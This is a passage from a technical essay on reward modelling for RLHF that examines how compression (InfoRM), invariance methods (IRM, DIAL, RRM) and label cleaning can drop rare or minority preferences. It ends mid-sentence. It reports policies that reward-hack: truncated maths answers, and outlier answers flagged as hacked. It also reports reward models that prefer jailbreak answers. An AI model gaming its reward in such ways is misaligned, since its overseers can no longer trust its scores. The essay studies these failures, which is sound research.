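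A later result suggests that even the recommended setting can remove too much. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) used InfoRM as a baseline, with 128 dimensions and β at 0.1, and found that InfoRM's accuracy collapsed during training on mathematics. The policy increasingly wrote truncated or incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer, so the grading program could not read them.

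Compression may explain this. If nearly every solution in the preference data had a boxed answer, the box would almost never distinguish the chosen solution from the rejected one. Recording the box in the summary would then bring no benefit, and a policy could stop writing it without losing any reward. A quality that is almost always present would be as easily lost as one that is almost always absent. This explanation remains a guess because the diagnosis covers what the policy wrote, not what the summary had lost.

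### The cost of recording a rare quality

Compression can be so strong that a model learns nothing. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. Their β, called the prediction weight here, multiplies the prediction term, so a larger value means weaker compression. InfoRM's β multiplies the compression term instead, so its recommended value of 0.1 corresponds to a prediction weight of about 10.

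Wu and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. The network did no better than guessing when the prediction weight was below 3.25, and its accuracy rose sharply above that value. With noisier labels, the threshold could reach about 500.

They also proved a condition under which learning is guaranteed to be worthwhile. Take any subset of the examples. Let p be the probability that an example belongs to it, and q the probability of the more common label within it. If the two labels are equally common overall, an ideal compressor learns something whenever

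prediction weight > (1/p − 1)/(2q − 1)²

The guarantee is set by the subset that makes the right-hand side smallest, which tends to be a large group of typical examples with a predictable label. In the noisy digits, the zeros make up half the data and 80% of them have the right label, so the right-hand side is 2.8, not far from the 3.25 in the experiment. For a subset that covers 1% of the data and is 95% predictable, it is 122.

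A weight of 122 is sufficient for learning a rare quality but not necessary, so the quality isn't always lost at lower weights. Finding out when it is lost requires comparing the information needed to record it with what it contributes.

Suppose that in a share p of pairs, exactly one answer warns that two medicines should not be taken together. The warning is equally often in the first or the second answer, and raters choose the answer containing it 95% of the time. In all other pairs, they choose either answer with equal probability. Recording whether the warning appears takes h(p) bits per pair, where the binary entropy h(p) is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. Recording which answer contains it takes one more bit in the share p of pairs where it appears, so the full record takes h(p) + p bits per pair on average. The record reduces uncertainty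 about the raters' choice by 0.71 bits each time the warning appears, or by an average of 0.71p bits per pair.

| Share of pairs with the quality | Cost of recording it (bits) | Prediction gained (bits) | Cost per bit gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.36 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.071 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.0071 | 12.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 0.00071 | 17.4 |

A full record is worthwhile when the prediction weight exceeds the last column. At a weight of 8, compression keeps a quality that appears in half the pairs and drops those that appear in 1% or 0.1%, although raters favour all of them equally when they appear. Rarer qualities take more bits to single out. Once a quality is rare, halving its frequency adds about one bit to the record of each appearance, while the benefit of each appearance stays at 0.71 bits. A partial record, which marks the warning in only some of the answers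 that contain it, takes somewhat fewer bits per bit gained, but still at least 10.7 at 1% and 15.4 at 0.1%.

Greater value can't make up for this, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit. A patient whose life depends on the warning and a reader who mildly appreciates it produce the same label. If raters chose the warning every single time, the cost per bit at a frequency of 0.1% would fall only from 17.4 to 12.4. (The same limit is why many weak preferences can outvote a few strong ones.)

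At InfoRM's recommended setting, a quality in this example must appear in about 4% of pairs to be worth recording in full. At a β of 0.01, the prediction weight is 100, and even a quality that appears in one pair in a million is worth recording. So in this example, rare qualities are lost at close to the compression strength at which reward hacking stopped in the 2025 experiments. The match is rough, since InfoRM penalises an upper bound on the information in the summary, and a trained network won't compress perfectly.

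The example is also too pessimistic because it assumes that raters respond only to the warning, so the summary needs a separate record of it. In real data, raters respond to many qualities, and the summary doesn't have to record which of them made an answer better. Suppose that a common quality, such as general clarity, distinguishes the two answers in every pair, and that raters follow it 80% of the time. One bit is then enough to mark the better answer. If the model can recognise the warning, it can use the same bit to mark the answer that contains it.

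The compressor then keeps the rare quality but not how strongly raters prefer it. A single bit can't separate answers that raters choose 95% of the time from those they choose 80% of the time, so both get a lead of about 1.4 points, although the warning should get 2.9. Recording the difference for a quality found in 1% of pairs would take about 60 bits per bit gained, far more than any setting near 10 would justify. An ideal compressor would therefore be more likely to undervalue such a quality than to drop it. A real one also has to learn to recognise the quality from very few examples.

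### Unusual answers as outliers

The 2025 version of InfoRM adds a second penalty, applied during policy training, that is more directly relevant to rare qualities. It is based on Miao and colleagues' finding that, in the compressed space, hacked answers lay far from the starting model's answers, while other answers from the trained policies stayed close to them. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

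They measure the distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average answer and allows for correlations between the dimensions. If the starting model's summaries follow a normal distribution, statistical theory gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. When that probability is below 1%, the method flags the answer as hacked. The share of flagged answers serves as an alarm during training. The policy's reward also falls with distance:

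reward − γ × distance

with a recommended γ of 0.1.

An unusual but excellent answer would lose reward under this formula. The distance does not depend on direction, so an answer far better than anything the starting model writes can be as distant as a far worse one. The penalty is larger for a quality that few of the starting model's answers have, because the dimension that records it barely varies among them, and an answer with that quality lies many standard deviations from the average.

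For a summary of 128 numbers, a typical answer's distance is about 11.3 and the threshold for flagging is about 13.0. An answer at the threshold loses only 0.17 points more than a typical one. If one dimension cleanly records a quality found in 1% of the starting model's answers, an answer with that quality lies ten standard deviations out in that dimension, which brings its total distance to 15.0. The method would flag it as hacked, and it would lose 0.37 points more than a typical answer. If only 0.1% of the starting answers had the quality, the distance would be 33.6 and the extra loss 2.2 points, which is most of the 2.9 points that a quality chosen 95% of the time should add. Noise in the summary would make these losses smaller.

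If compression removes a rare quality from the summary, an answer with that quality looks ordinary and gets no reward for it. If the quality stays in the summary, the answer is rewarded for it but looks like an outlier, so the distance penalty applies.

The evidence for treating outliers as hacked comes from GPT-4, which sorted answers by whether they were highly repetitive, too cautious about harmless requests, or off-topic. The comparison has no group for answers that were unusual because they were better. It shows that bad answers end up as outliers, and that most outliers among these policies' answers were bad, but an expert's answer might be just as distant. Judging caution is also subjective, since a warning that one reader finds excessive may be why another prefers the answer.

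There is still a good argument for the penalty. The reward model was trained on few answers like the unusual one, so the high score it gives may be an error. Miao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions including a linear reward, their penalty amounts to training the policy on the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. A developer who can't tell a brilliant answer from an exploit may reasonably distrust both. The usual alternative penalises unlikely wording, so it also discourages unusual answers, even when their compressed summary is ordinary.

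The measured benefit of the distance penalty depended on the task. With Llama 2, InfoRM with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 16.3% on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, where some hacking had remained. On a general set of instructions, it won 28.6% and lost 27.6%, so there was almost no average gain to offset any harm the penalty does to unusual answers.

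### What pruned image classifiers forgot

The clearest experiments on what compression removes are older ones from image recognition, where compression shrinks the network instead of the summary. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer digits. Engineers had found that both could make a network much smaller with little loss of accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* whether that small loss was spread evenly.

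They trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs. Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether pruning had changed accuracy by more or less than the average. They also looked for images on which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned networks differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones.

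| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than one point, but accuracy on 170 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the others, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. Pruning 30% of the weights affected 68 classes, which is weaker evidence because a 5% significance test on 1,000 classes would produce about 50 by chance. Quantization did less damage than heavy pruning, and the most aggressive form that Hooker and colleagues tried affected 119 classes.

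Comparing predictions before and after compression requires no correct labels, so it is useful when nobody knows in advance what might have been lost, but it does need a control. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, but changed the predictions for 2,019 images, which is more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Many of these may be borderline images on which any two batches of networks would disagree. It is harder to explain the rise to 5,136 images at 90% pruning by such disagreement.

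To find out what the affected images had in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, without telling them which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) and more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). Paintings, cartoons and other abstract depictions were also more common among them (6% against 3%).

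So pruning affected both errors that a developer would want to remove and rare or difficult cases they would want to keep. People had to look at the images to tell the two apart, because the changed predictions alone were not enough.

Rarity and difficulty are hard to separate in this kind of evidence. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, a 2022 study of face images, reports that heavy pruning did not reduce accuracy for a group that made up 42% of the data but sharply reduced it for a group that made up 7%. But accuracy for the smaller group was already much lower before pruning. It may have fallen further because the group had few images, because the network had never learned them well, or because having few images had kept the network from learning them well.

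### Compressed language models and reward models

Research on language models has found similar unevenness, though rarity is only part of the explanation. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that compressed models usually retained broad academic knowledge better than obscure knowledge about particular characters and roles. The gap was modest under quantization and wider when compression removed weights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) lists earlier findings of losses in knowledge-heavy tasks, in the use of long texts and in languages with little training data.

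*UniComp* (2026) found that multiple-choice knowledge was among the abilities that compression preserved best. One pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of the original's performance on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning. Reasoning is not a rare use of language models, so this result would not follow from a rule that compression removes whatever is rarest.

The more consistent finding is that averages hide changes. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study in which quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), one form of quantization made a model about 6 percentage points more likely to prefer stereotypes about men and about 4 points less likely to prefer stereotypes about women, so the overall change was close to zero. Results also depend on what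 is measured. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found larger disparities between groups in the text that quantized models wrote, but almost none in the probabilities they assigned to a simple yes.

That last result shows why it is risky to check a reward model only by its scores on fixed answers, since small differences in probability can become larger differences in what a model writes.

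No published study appears to have tested directly whether a compressed reward model loses rare preferences first. InfoRM's collapse in mathematics is the closest case, and its cause is uncertain. The pruning experiments are an imperfect guide because pruning removes weights, whereas a reward model with an information bottleneck has about as many weights as an ordinary one.

Researchers could test this directly by planting the same quality in 50%, 10% and 1% of preference pairs, keeping its effect on the labels constant, and training reward models at several compression strengths. To separate rarity from a shortage of examples, they would also have to enlarge the datasets until each contained the same number of pairs with the quality. The compression calculation predicts that under strong compression the quality would still lose more of its reward where it is rarer, no matter how many examples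 the model had seen.

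## Invariance rules and preferences that depend on context

Compression drops features that add too little to the prediction of raters' choices, whereas an invariance rule can drop a feature that predicts those choices well in only some data sources. Such a rule may therefore remove preferences that people hold only for some kinds of question.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known version of the rule is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns each example into features, and weights w, which turn the features into a prediction. If Rₑ(w∘Φ) is the average loss in source e, the task is to

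minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every source e

Minimizing the sum alone is ordinary training on all the data. The condition also requires that refitting the weights on any single source would not lower the loss on that source. For the usual losses, this means that examples with the same features have the same expected label in every source where those features occur.

Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. For each source, it calculates how steeply the loss changes as all the predictions scale up or down, then adds λ times the square of that slope to the loss.

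IRM assumes that a real feature has the same relationship to the label in every source, though the feature may be common in one and rare in another. This assumption is stricter for choices than for measurements, because noise can leave the average measurement unchanged but still alter how often an option is chosen. Suppose two groups of raters value correctness equally, but one group is careless, so the correct answer wins 80% of comparisons in one source and 70% in the other. The best Bradley–Terry weights are then 1.39 and 0.85, and IRM's exact rule would reject correctness because no single weight fits both.

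Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed how the rule treats useful features whose relation to the label changes between sources. Their model contains both these features and others with a fixed relation to the label. They call the changing ones "environmental" rather than "spurious", because such a feature may have a real connection to the label. The optimal invariant predictor does not use any environmental feature, however informative it is in the available sources. In return, it has the best guaranteed performance in the worst possible new source. This trade-off is sensible for recognising cows on beaches, but less so for a reward model that will keep receiving the kinds of question it was trained on.

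### Citations in academic and casual questions

Suppose every comparison is between an answer with citations and an equally good one without. Raters choose the cited answer in 80% of academic comparisons and 50% of casual ones. The best weight for citations is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that the cited answer wins.

| How the weight is fitted | Weight for citations | Predicted share won by the cited answer |
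|---|---|---|
| Academic comparisons only | 1.39 | 80% |
| Casual comparisons only | 0 | 50% |
| Equal amounts of both, pooled | 0.62 | 65% |
| One invariant weight | 0 | 50% |

The pooled weight is too low for academic questions and too high for casual ones, but it still predicts the raters' choice in 80% of academic comparisons, because any positive weight would. An invariant weight must be zero, so accuracy on academic comparisons falls to chance. The invariant model also gains no accuracy on casual questions, because the raters had no preference there to predict.

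The invariant weight does have one advantage over the pooled reward, which would fill casual conversation with references. With the policy-training penalty β at 0.1, a lead of 0.62 points multiplies the odds of a cited answer by about 490. Casual raters in this example wouldn't mind the references, but real ones might.

Pooling may be no safer than IRM when a preference depends on context. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, notes that people may prefer cautious answers in safety-critical domains and dislike them in casual conversation. If caution won 80% of comparisons in one source and 20% in the other, its pooled weight would be zero too. Ordinary training would lose the preference as completely as IRM, unless the model could take the kind of question into account.

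In practice, IRM's penalty shrinks the weight but doesn't reduce it to zero. In the citations example, the best weight is about 0.18 when λ is 10 and 0.02 when λ is 100. With a weight that small, the reward model still ranks the cited answer first if the answers are otherwise equal, but almost any other difference between them will outweigh the citations.

IRM can also keep features it should drop. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in the linear case, it reliably removes all the environmental features only if there are more sources than environmental features. Otherwise it can combine features so that their variation across sources cancels out. Suppose that casual raters choose the answer with a joke 80% of the time, academic raters choose the answer with citations 80% of the time, neither group cares about the other feature, and jokes and citations occur independently. An answer with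 both then beats an answer with neither 80% of the time in either source. The number of these features in an answer has the same relationship to raters' choices in both sources, so IRM can keep that count and reward jokes in academic answers. Preference datasets probably differ in far more ways than there are datasets, which makes such combinations likely.

Results on text fit this account. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted misleading cues in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and varied the strength of the cues between two training sources. Compared with ordinary training, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on data like the training data and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points on data where the cues were reversed.

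Most of the planted cues were meaningless, but another of their experiments used the names of real actors, which a language model already associates with other things. They added Morgan Freeman's name to some positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's to some negative ones. The ordinary classifier was right 87.0% of the time when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it conflicted with it. Under a strong invariance penalty, these figures were 72.6% and 67.1%. But accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell, from 75.9% to 71.6%, so the penalty seems to have removed more than the planted association. These were small classifiers with one trainable layer, so the loss may differ in size for reward models.

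### When the prompt reveals the context

A good reply to the citations example is that "has citations" was a badly chosen feature, because its effect varies. The effect of "has citations and answers an academic question" is stable. Academic raters choose an answer with this feature 80% of the time, and it never occurs in casual comparisons, so IRM can keep it with its full weight of 1.39.

To use this feature, the reward model has to weight citations differently depending on the prompt. Adding a fixed bonus for academic prompts won't work, because both answers would get it and it would cancel out. Large networks can learn to combine prompt and answer in this way, but not reliably. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on prompts written to call for one of four styles of answer. For instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation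 suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Three Skywork reward models averaged between 65% and 70%, so they often missed a preference that the prompt made clear.

Another problem with the reply is that it applies equally to biases when each source contains only one kind of question. IRM compares features only where they occur in both sources, so if all the academic questions are in one source, any feature tied to academic questions passes untested. "Has triple spaces and answers an academic question" would pass as easily as the citations feature, and a sufficiently flexible model could keep every bias it had.

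A better design mixes the contexts within each source. Suppose 80% of the prompts in one dataset are academic and 20% in another. The cited answer then wins 74% of comparisons in the first dataset and 56% in the second, so citations alone fail the invariance test. Citations in academic answers pass because they win 80% of comparisons in both datasets. A feature of academic answers that only one dataset's raters reward still fails. With sources like these, IRM works as intended and keeps the preference that depends on context.

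None of this helps if the context is hidden from the reward model. "What causes inflation?" could come from a student writing an essay or from someone making conversation. If raters knew which it was but the reward model is given only the question, no feature of the text can separate the two cases. IRM then treats the preference for citations as unstable and drops it. The user's identity is often hidden in the same way.

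Real preference datasets differ like this. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three datasets of human choices encourage various traits, with positive scores for traits that raters favour. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM, but 0.01 in general data from a chatbot arena. The arena data also barely encouraged less harmful answers or ethical considerations. Requiring exact invariance across the three datasets would discard all these preferences. Keeping them all at full strength would not necessarily be right either, because the datasets differ in their prompts, their raters and the answers on offer, and we can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters.

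Invariance is easier to defend when the sources differ only in something that should be irrelevant. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses different wordings of the same intent as its sources. A dangerous request should stay dangerous when someone rephrases it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead make the reward insensitive to a chosen list of properties, such as length and tone. They assume in their model that spurious and valued features don't overlap. This is false for any partly genuine feature, such as a warm tone, which may be flattery in one answer and kindness in another.

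### Reward models that hide the source

Some methods go further than IRM and make it hard to tell from the representation which source an example came from. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, did this to transfer preferences from a domain with labels to one without. Their method, DIAL, works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
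2. A reward head learns to predict raters' choices from the embeddings in the labelled domain.
3. A second head, the critic, learns to separate embeddings of the two domains.
4. The language model learns to produce embeddings that the critic can't separate.

This prevents the fix from the citations example. If one domain is academic and the other casual, a feature that records "citations in an academic question" reveals the domain, so training discourages it. A feature that records only citations can stay if they are equally common in both domains.

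If only the academic questions have labels, DIAL learns a weight of 1.39 and applies it to casual questions too, whereas if only the casual questions have labels, it learns a weight of zero and applies that to academic ones. DIAL never compares choices across domains, so it can't detect that they differ. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that both domains share a single true reward, and bounds the error in the unlabelled domain by the error in the labelled one plus a term proportional to the distance between the domains.

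| Transfer | Trained on labelled domain only | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal to noisy writing (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset (accuracy) | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Essay fragments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL improved on the plain model in every experiment, and across languages it matched a model trained on labels from the target language. But in the first two experiments, Wu and Choudhury created one domain by translating or rewriting the other and kept the labels. In the third, both domains came from the same dataset. Preferences were therefore the same in both domains by design.

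Only the essay experiment used separate human judgements of different material, and DIAL remained furthest from the model trained on target labels in that experiment. Wu and Choudhury suggest that fragments and full essays are too dissimilar for their embeddings to align well. Alternatively, people may judge a full essay by standards, such as overall structure, that hardly apply to a fragment. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

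Hiding the source can still remove patterns that really are accidents of the training data. In one test, models had to pick the odd one out of five foods. A model trained only on sets of four fruits and one other item learned to pick whatever wasn't a fruit, and on other categories it often did no better than guessing. DIAL, which also saw unlabelled sets from those categories, learned the intended rule. This benefits a developer who is confident that preferences are the same in both domains.

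### Invariance applied to the policy

A method with a similar name carries much less risk for context-dependent preferences. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, apply invariance to the policy's results and leave the reward model unchanged. During training, a classifier sorts the policy's answers into two groups so that their average rewards differ as much as possible. The policy then maximises its average reward minus a penalty on that difference. For answers in the lower-scoring group, the method also lets the policy move further from its starting point.

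If the reward model gives 1.39 points for citations in academic answers and none in casual ones, it continues to do so. The policy can earn those points by citing sources only in academic answers. It has to score equally well in both groups, but no particular feature has to earn the same reward in both.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by comparing the new policy with one trained in the standard way, with a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. On requests for help, human judges preferred the new policy in 28.5% of comparisons and the standard one in 10.8%, with ties in the rest. They also preferred the new policy on harmful prompts, by 38.7% to 25.8%, and on summaries, by 37.1% to 20.2%. Most of the gain came from the group penalty. Without it, GPT-4 judged the two policies almost equal on harmful prompts, at 31.1% to 30.1%.

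The experiments didn't test whether preferences that vary by context survived, so the argument that they do relies on how the method works. Another weakness is that a gap in reward between two groups of prompts may reflect an arbitrary difference in level rather than worse answers in one group, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the overall level of reward for each prompt.

### The opposite rule

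In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) start from nearly the opposite assumption. They divide the causes of a rater's choice into a contextual signal, which depends on how well each answer serves the prompt, and artifacts, such as length, formatting and stock phrases, which depend on the answers alone. They hold that a robust reward model should respond only to the contextual signal.

Applied strictly, the two rules treat the same preferences very differently:

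| Preference in the data | Invariance across sources | RRM's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, valued only in academic answers | Removed unless the model can use the context | Kept |
| Clarity, valued in every answer | Kept | Removed if it counts as a property of the answer alone |
| Padding, rewarded in every answer | Kept | Removed |
| Triple spaces, rewarded in one dataset | Removed | Removed |

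RRM carries out its rule by borrowing answers from other prompts. For each original pair, it takes the four answers from two other randomly chosen pairs and adds 14 new comparisons:

- In eight, one of the prompt's own answers faces a borrowed one, and the label says that the prompt's own answer wins.
- In six, two borrowed answers face each other, and the label says that they tie.

Two answers about baking count as a tie when the question was about tax, because neither helps the person who asked. If a reward model strongly prefers one of them, the preference presumably comes from something unrelated to the question.

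### Clarity and courtesy

Two answers about baking can also differ in clarity or courtesy. A tie label tells the reward model that this difference is worth nothing. Suppose the clearer answer wins 80% of the original comparisons, which gives clarity a weight of 1.39. With six ties for every original pair, and a model that gives clarity a single fixed weight, the clearer answer wins only 54% of these comparisons on average. The weight falls to 0.17. (The comparisons between own and borrowed answers are left out here, on the assumption that relevance alone settles them.)

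Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, define a tie more strictly, as two answers that are equal in everything people value and differ only in spurious features. They create such pairs by changing a known spurious feature of a preferred answer. Borrowed answers don't meet this definition, because nobody has checked that they are equally clear, polite or accurate.

Moya and colleagues also show that a tie has more effect when the model's scores for the two answers are further apart. If the scores differ by m, the push towards equal scores is proportional to tanh(m/2). The push is 60% of its maximum for a gap of 1.39 points and 10% for a gap of 0.2 points.

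RRM's filter keeps only the ties where an ordinary reward model clearly prefers one answer. To save computation, Liu and colleagues first train this model, run it on half of the new comparisons, and keep those where its predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2. A tie has a true probability of 0.5, so they keep it only if the model gives one answer at least a 70% chance of winning, which requires a score gap of at least 0.85 points. A mild preference for courtesy would create few such ties by itself, while a strong preference for clarity would create many.

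Two things limit the damage. First, the original pairs stay in training. After filtering, they make up 700,000 of the 2.4 million examples, and they still show raters choosing the clearer of two relevant answers. Second, a flexible reward model can fit all the data, including both the original labels and the ties, by learning that clarity counts only when an answer is relevant. This is also reasonable, since a clear answer to the wrong question is useless.

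But a bias towards padding could survive in the same way. A model could learn that length counts only when an answer is relevant, and it would fit every label equally well while keeping its length bias. If RRM reduces the bias towards long answers, its models can't be preserving all of it this way. They may then also be losing some of their preference for clarity, because the tie labels don't distinguish clarity from padding.

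### Weighing RRM's results

Liu and colleagues trained both reward models from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model, and tested them on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The gain on hard chat comparisons is large. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and coding less. That could explain why RRM didn't help with reasoning, but not why reasoning accuracy fell by four points. The fall might have come from the borrowed comparisons, which train the model to prefer answers that fit the topic but do little to help it tell which of two solutions on the same topic is correct.

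Policies trained on the two models' judgements also differed. RRM's policy averaged 1,723 characters per answer and the ordinary model's 2,416. RRM's policy had a higher length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval (52.5% versus 33.5%) and a higher score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (8.31 versus 7.27). The gap in uncorrected win rate was much smaller (43.3% versus 41.1%), but RRM's policy still came out ahead with shorter answers.

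These results are evidence against a severe loss of clarity, because a policy that had stopped writing clearly would probably not have won more comparisons, especially with shorter answers. They are weaker evidence against a moderate loss, because none of these tests scores clarity separately, and a gain from removing padding could hide it. The effect on courtesy is even less certain. To test RRM on a planted artifact, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers, and RRM was less biased toward the phrase than the ordinary model. That was right for a stock phrase inserted at random, but the method would have trouble distinguishing such a phrase from a polite opening that people appreciate.

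The ties may matter less than the rule suggests. Liu and colleagues trained a version of RRM without them, and its policy scored 8.44 on MT-Bench and won 51.7% of the length-controlled comparisons, almost the same as the full method. Most of RRM's benefit therefore seems to come from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats a borrowed one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random ones from other prompts is effective.

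Dropping the ties would remove the most obvious threat to clarity while losing little. Some threat would remain because the filter also keeps comparisons in which the ordinary model scored an irrelevant answer too highly. These answers are always labeled as the losers, and they are likely to have generally appealing qualities such as length or clarity. In RRM's filtered data, the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, the reverse of the original data. The filter could also have made the rejected answers clearer on average than the chosen ones, but Liu and colleagues measured only length.

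Later methods have kept the general idea. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from an answer, and uses the decoder's error to guide the reward model towards information that depends on the prompt. A courteous reply and a curt one can reveal that intent equally well, so this signal would do little to make the reward model favour courtesy. As with RRM, any preference for courtesy has to come from the original labels.

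*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* offers a way to protect such qualities. A language model lists the qualities that matter for answering each prompt, and the method creates training pairs that differ in them. Clarity can appear on every list and citations only on the lists for academic prompts, so neither has to pass a general test of whether it varies from prompt to prompt. The protection depends on the language model's judgement, because these pairs don't protect a quality that it leaves off the list.

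## Label cleaning and the preferences of minority users

A reward model can lose a minority preference before anyone tries to debias it. If its input doesn't show who is asking, it has to give a single score to an answer that some users need and others would rather not read. Ordinary training sets that score by how many people prefer the answer, not by how much it matters to them. Developers may then clean the labels, assuming that choices that disagree with the majority are mistakes, and this can remove a preference that was already outvoted.

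### One score for users who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater followed, and a lapse of attention.

Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps most users slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

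Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Including the information then benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the choices go against it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores the answer with the information 1.39 lower than the answer without it.

Suppose instead that the low-income students gain only 2 points. Including the information then loses users 0.4 points on average, but every user makes the same choice as before. The recorded comparisons are therefore the same in both cases, even though the information helps on average in the first and does harm in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data.

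Numerical ratings could recover the average if everyone used the same scale. But averaging ratings gives more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### What ordinary training computes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward-model training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater chooses it over each alternative. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give any answer any score.

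The Borda count amounts to a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more, the result depends on the alternatives. Suppose the chatbot can leave out the grant, mention it briefly, or write only about it. In a different group of users, 60% prefer no mention, then the brief mention, then the answer only about the grant. The other 40% prefer the brief mention, then the answer only about the grant, then no mention.

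| Answer | How often raters choose it over an alternative |
|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 60% |
| Brief note | 70% |
| Only about the grant | 20% |

The reward model ranks the brief note first, although 60% of users would rather have no mention. The note scores higher because it is always preferred to the third answer, which is entirely about the grant. Without that third answer, the note would rank below the answer with no mention. So a minority preference can survive ordinary training, but its survival can depend on which other answers the developer happened to collect.

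This also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% falsely said they preferred the answer entirely about the grant to the brief note, the note's count would fall to 40% and their actual favourite would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary training does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise that is equally large for every answer, except for some unusual kinds of noise. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because users differ much more about the grant than about other content.

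Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset shows how hidden context can affect a reward model. Raters judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the whole set has no information about which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. It was also less accurate about helpfulness than a model trained only on the helpfulness labels (68.2% against 72.6%). As a remedy, the researchers proposed a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, which is mainly useful for detecting such conflicts.

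### Correcting labels towards one true preference

Mistakes and minority preferences can produce the same data. If all users dislike reading about the grant but one choice in five is a mistake, the data look the same as when one user in five wants to read about it. Label cleaning treats the dissenting choices as mistakes in both cases.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, make this assumption explicit. Their method learns from reactions to single answers, such as likes, and not from pairs. It assumes that each answer has one true preference, either 1 for liked or 0 for disliked, and that the recorded label r sometimes flips it. If μ is the probability that a true 1 appears as 0, and ν is the probability that a true 0 appears as 1, the corrected label is

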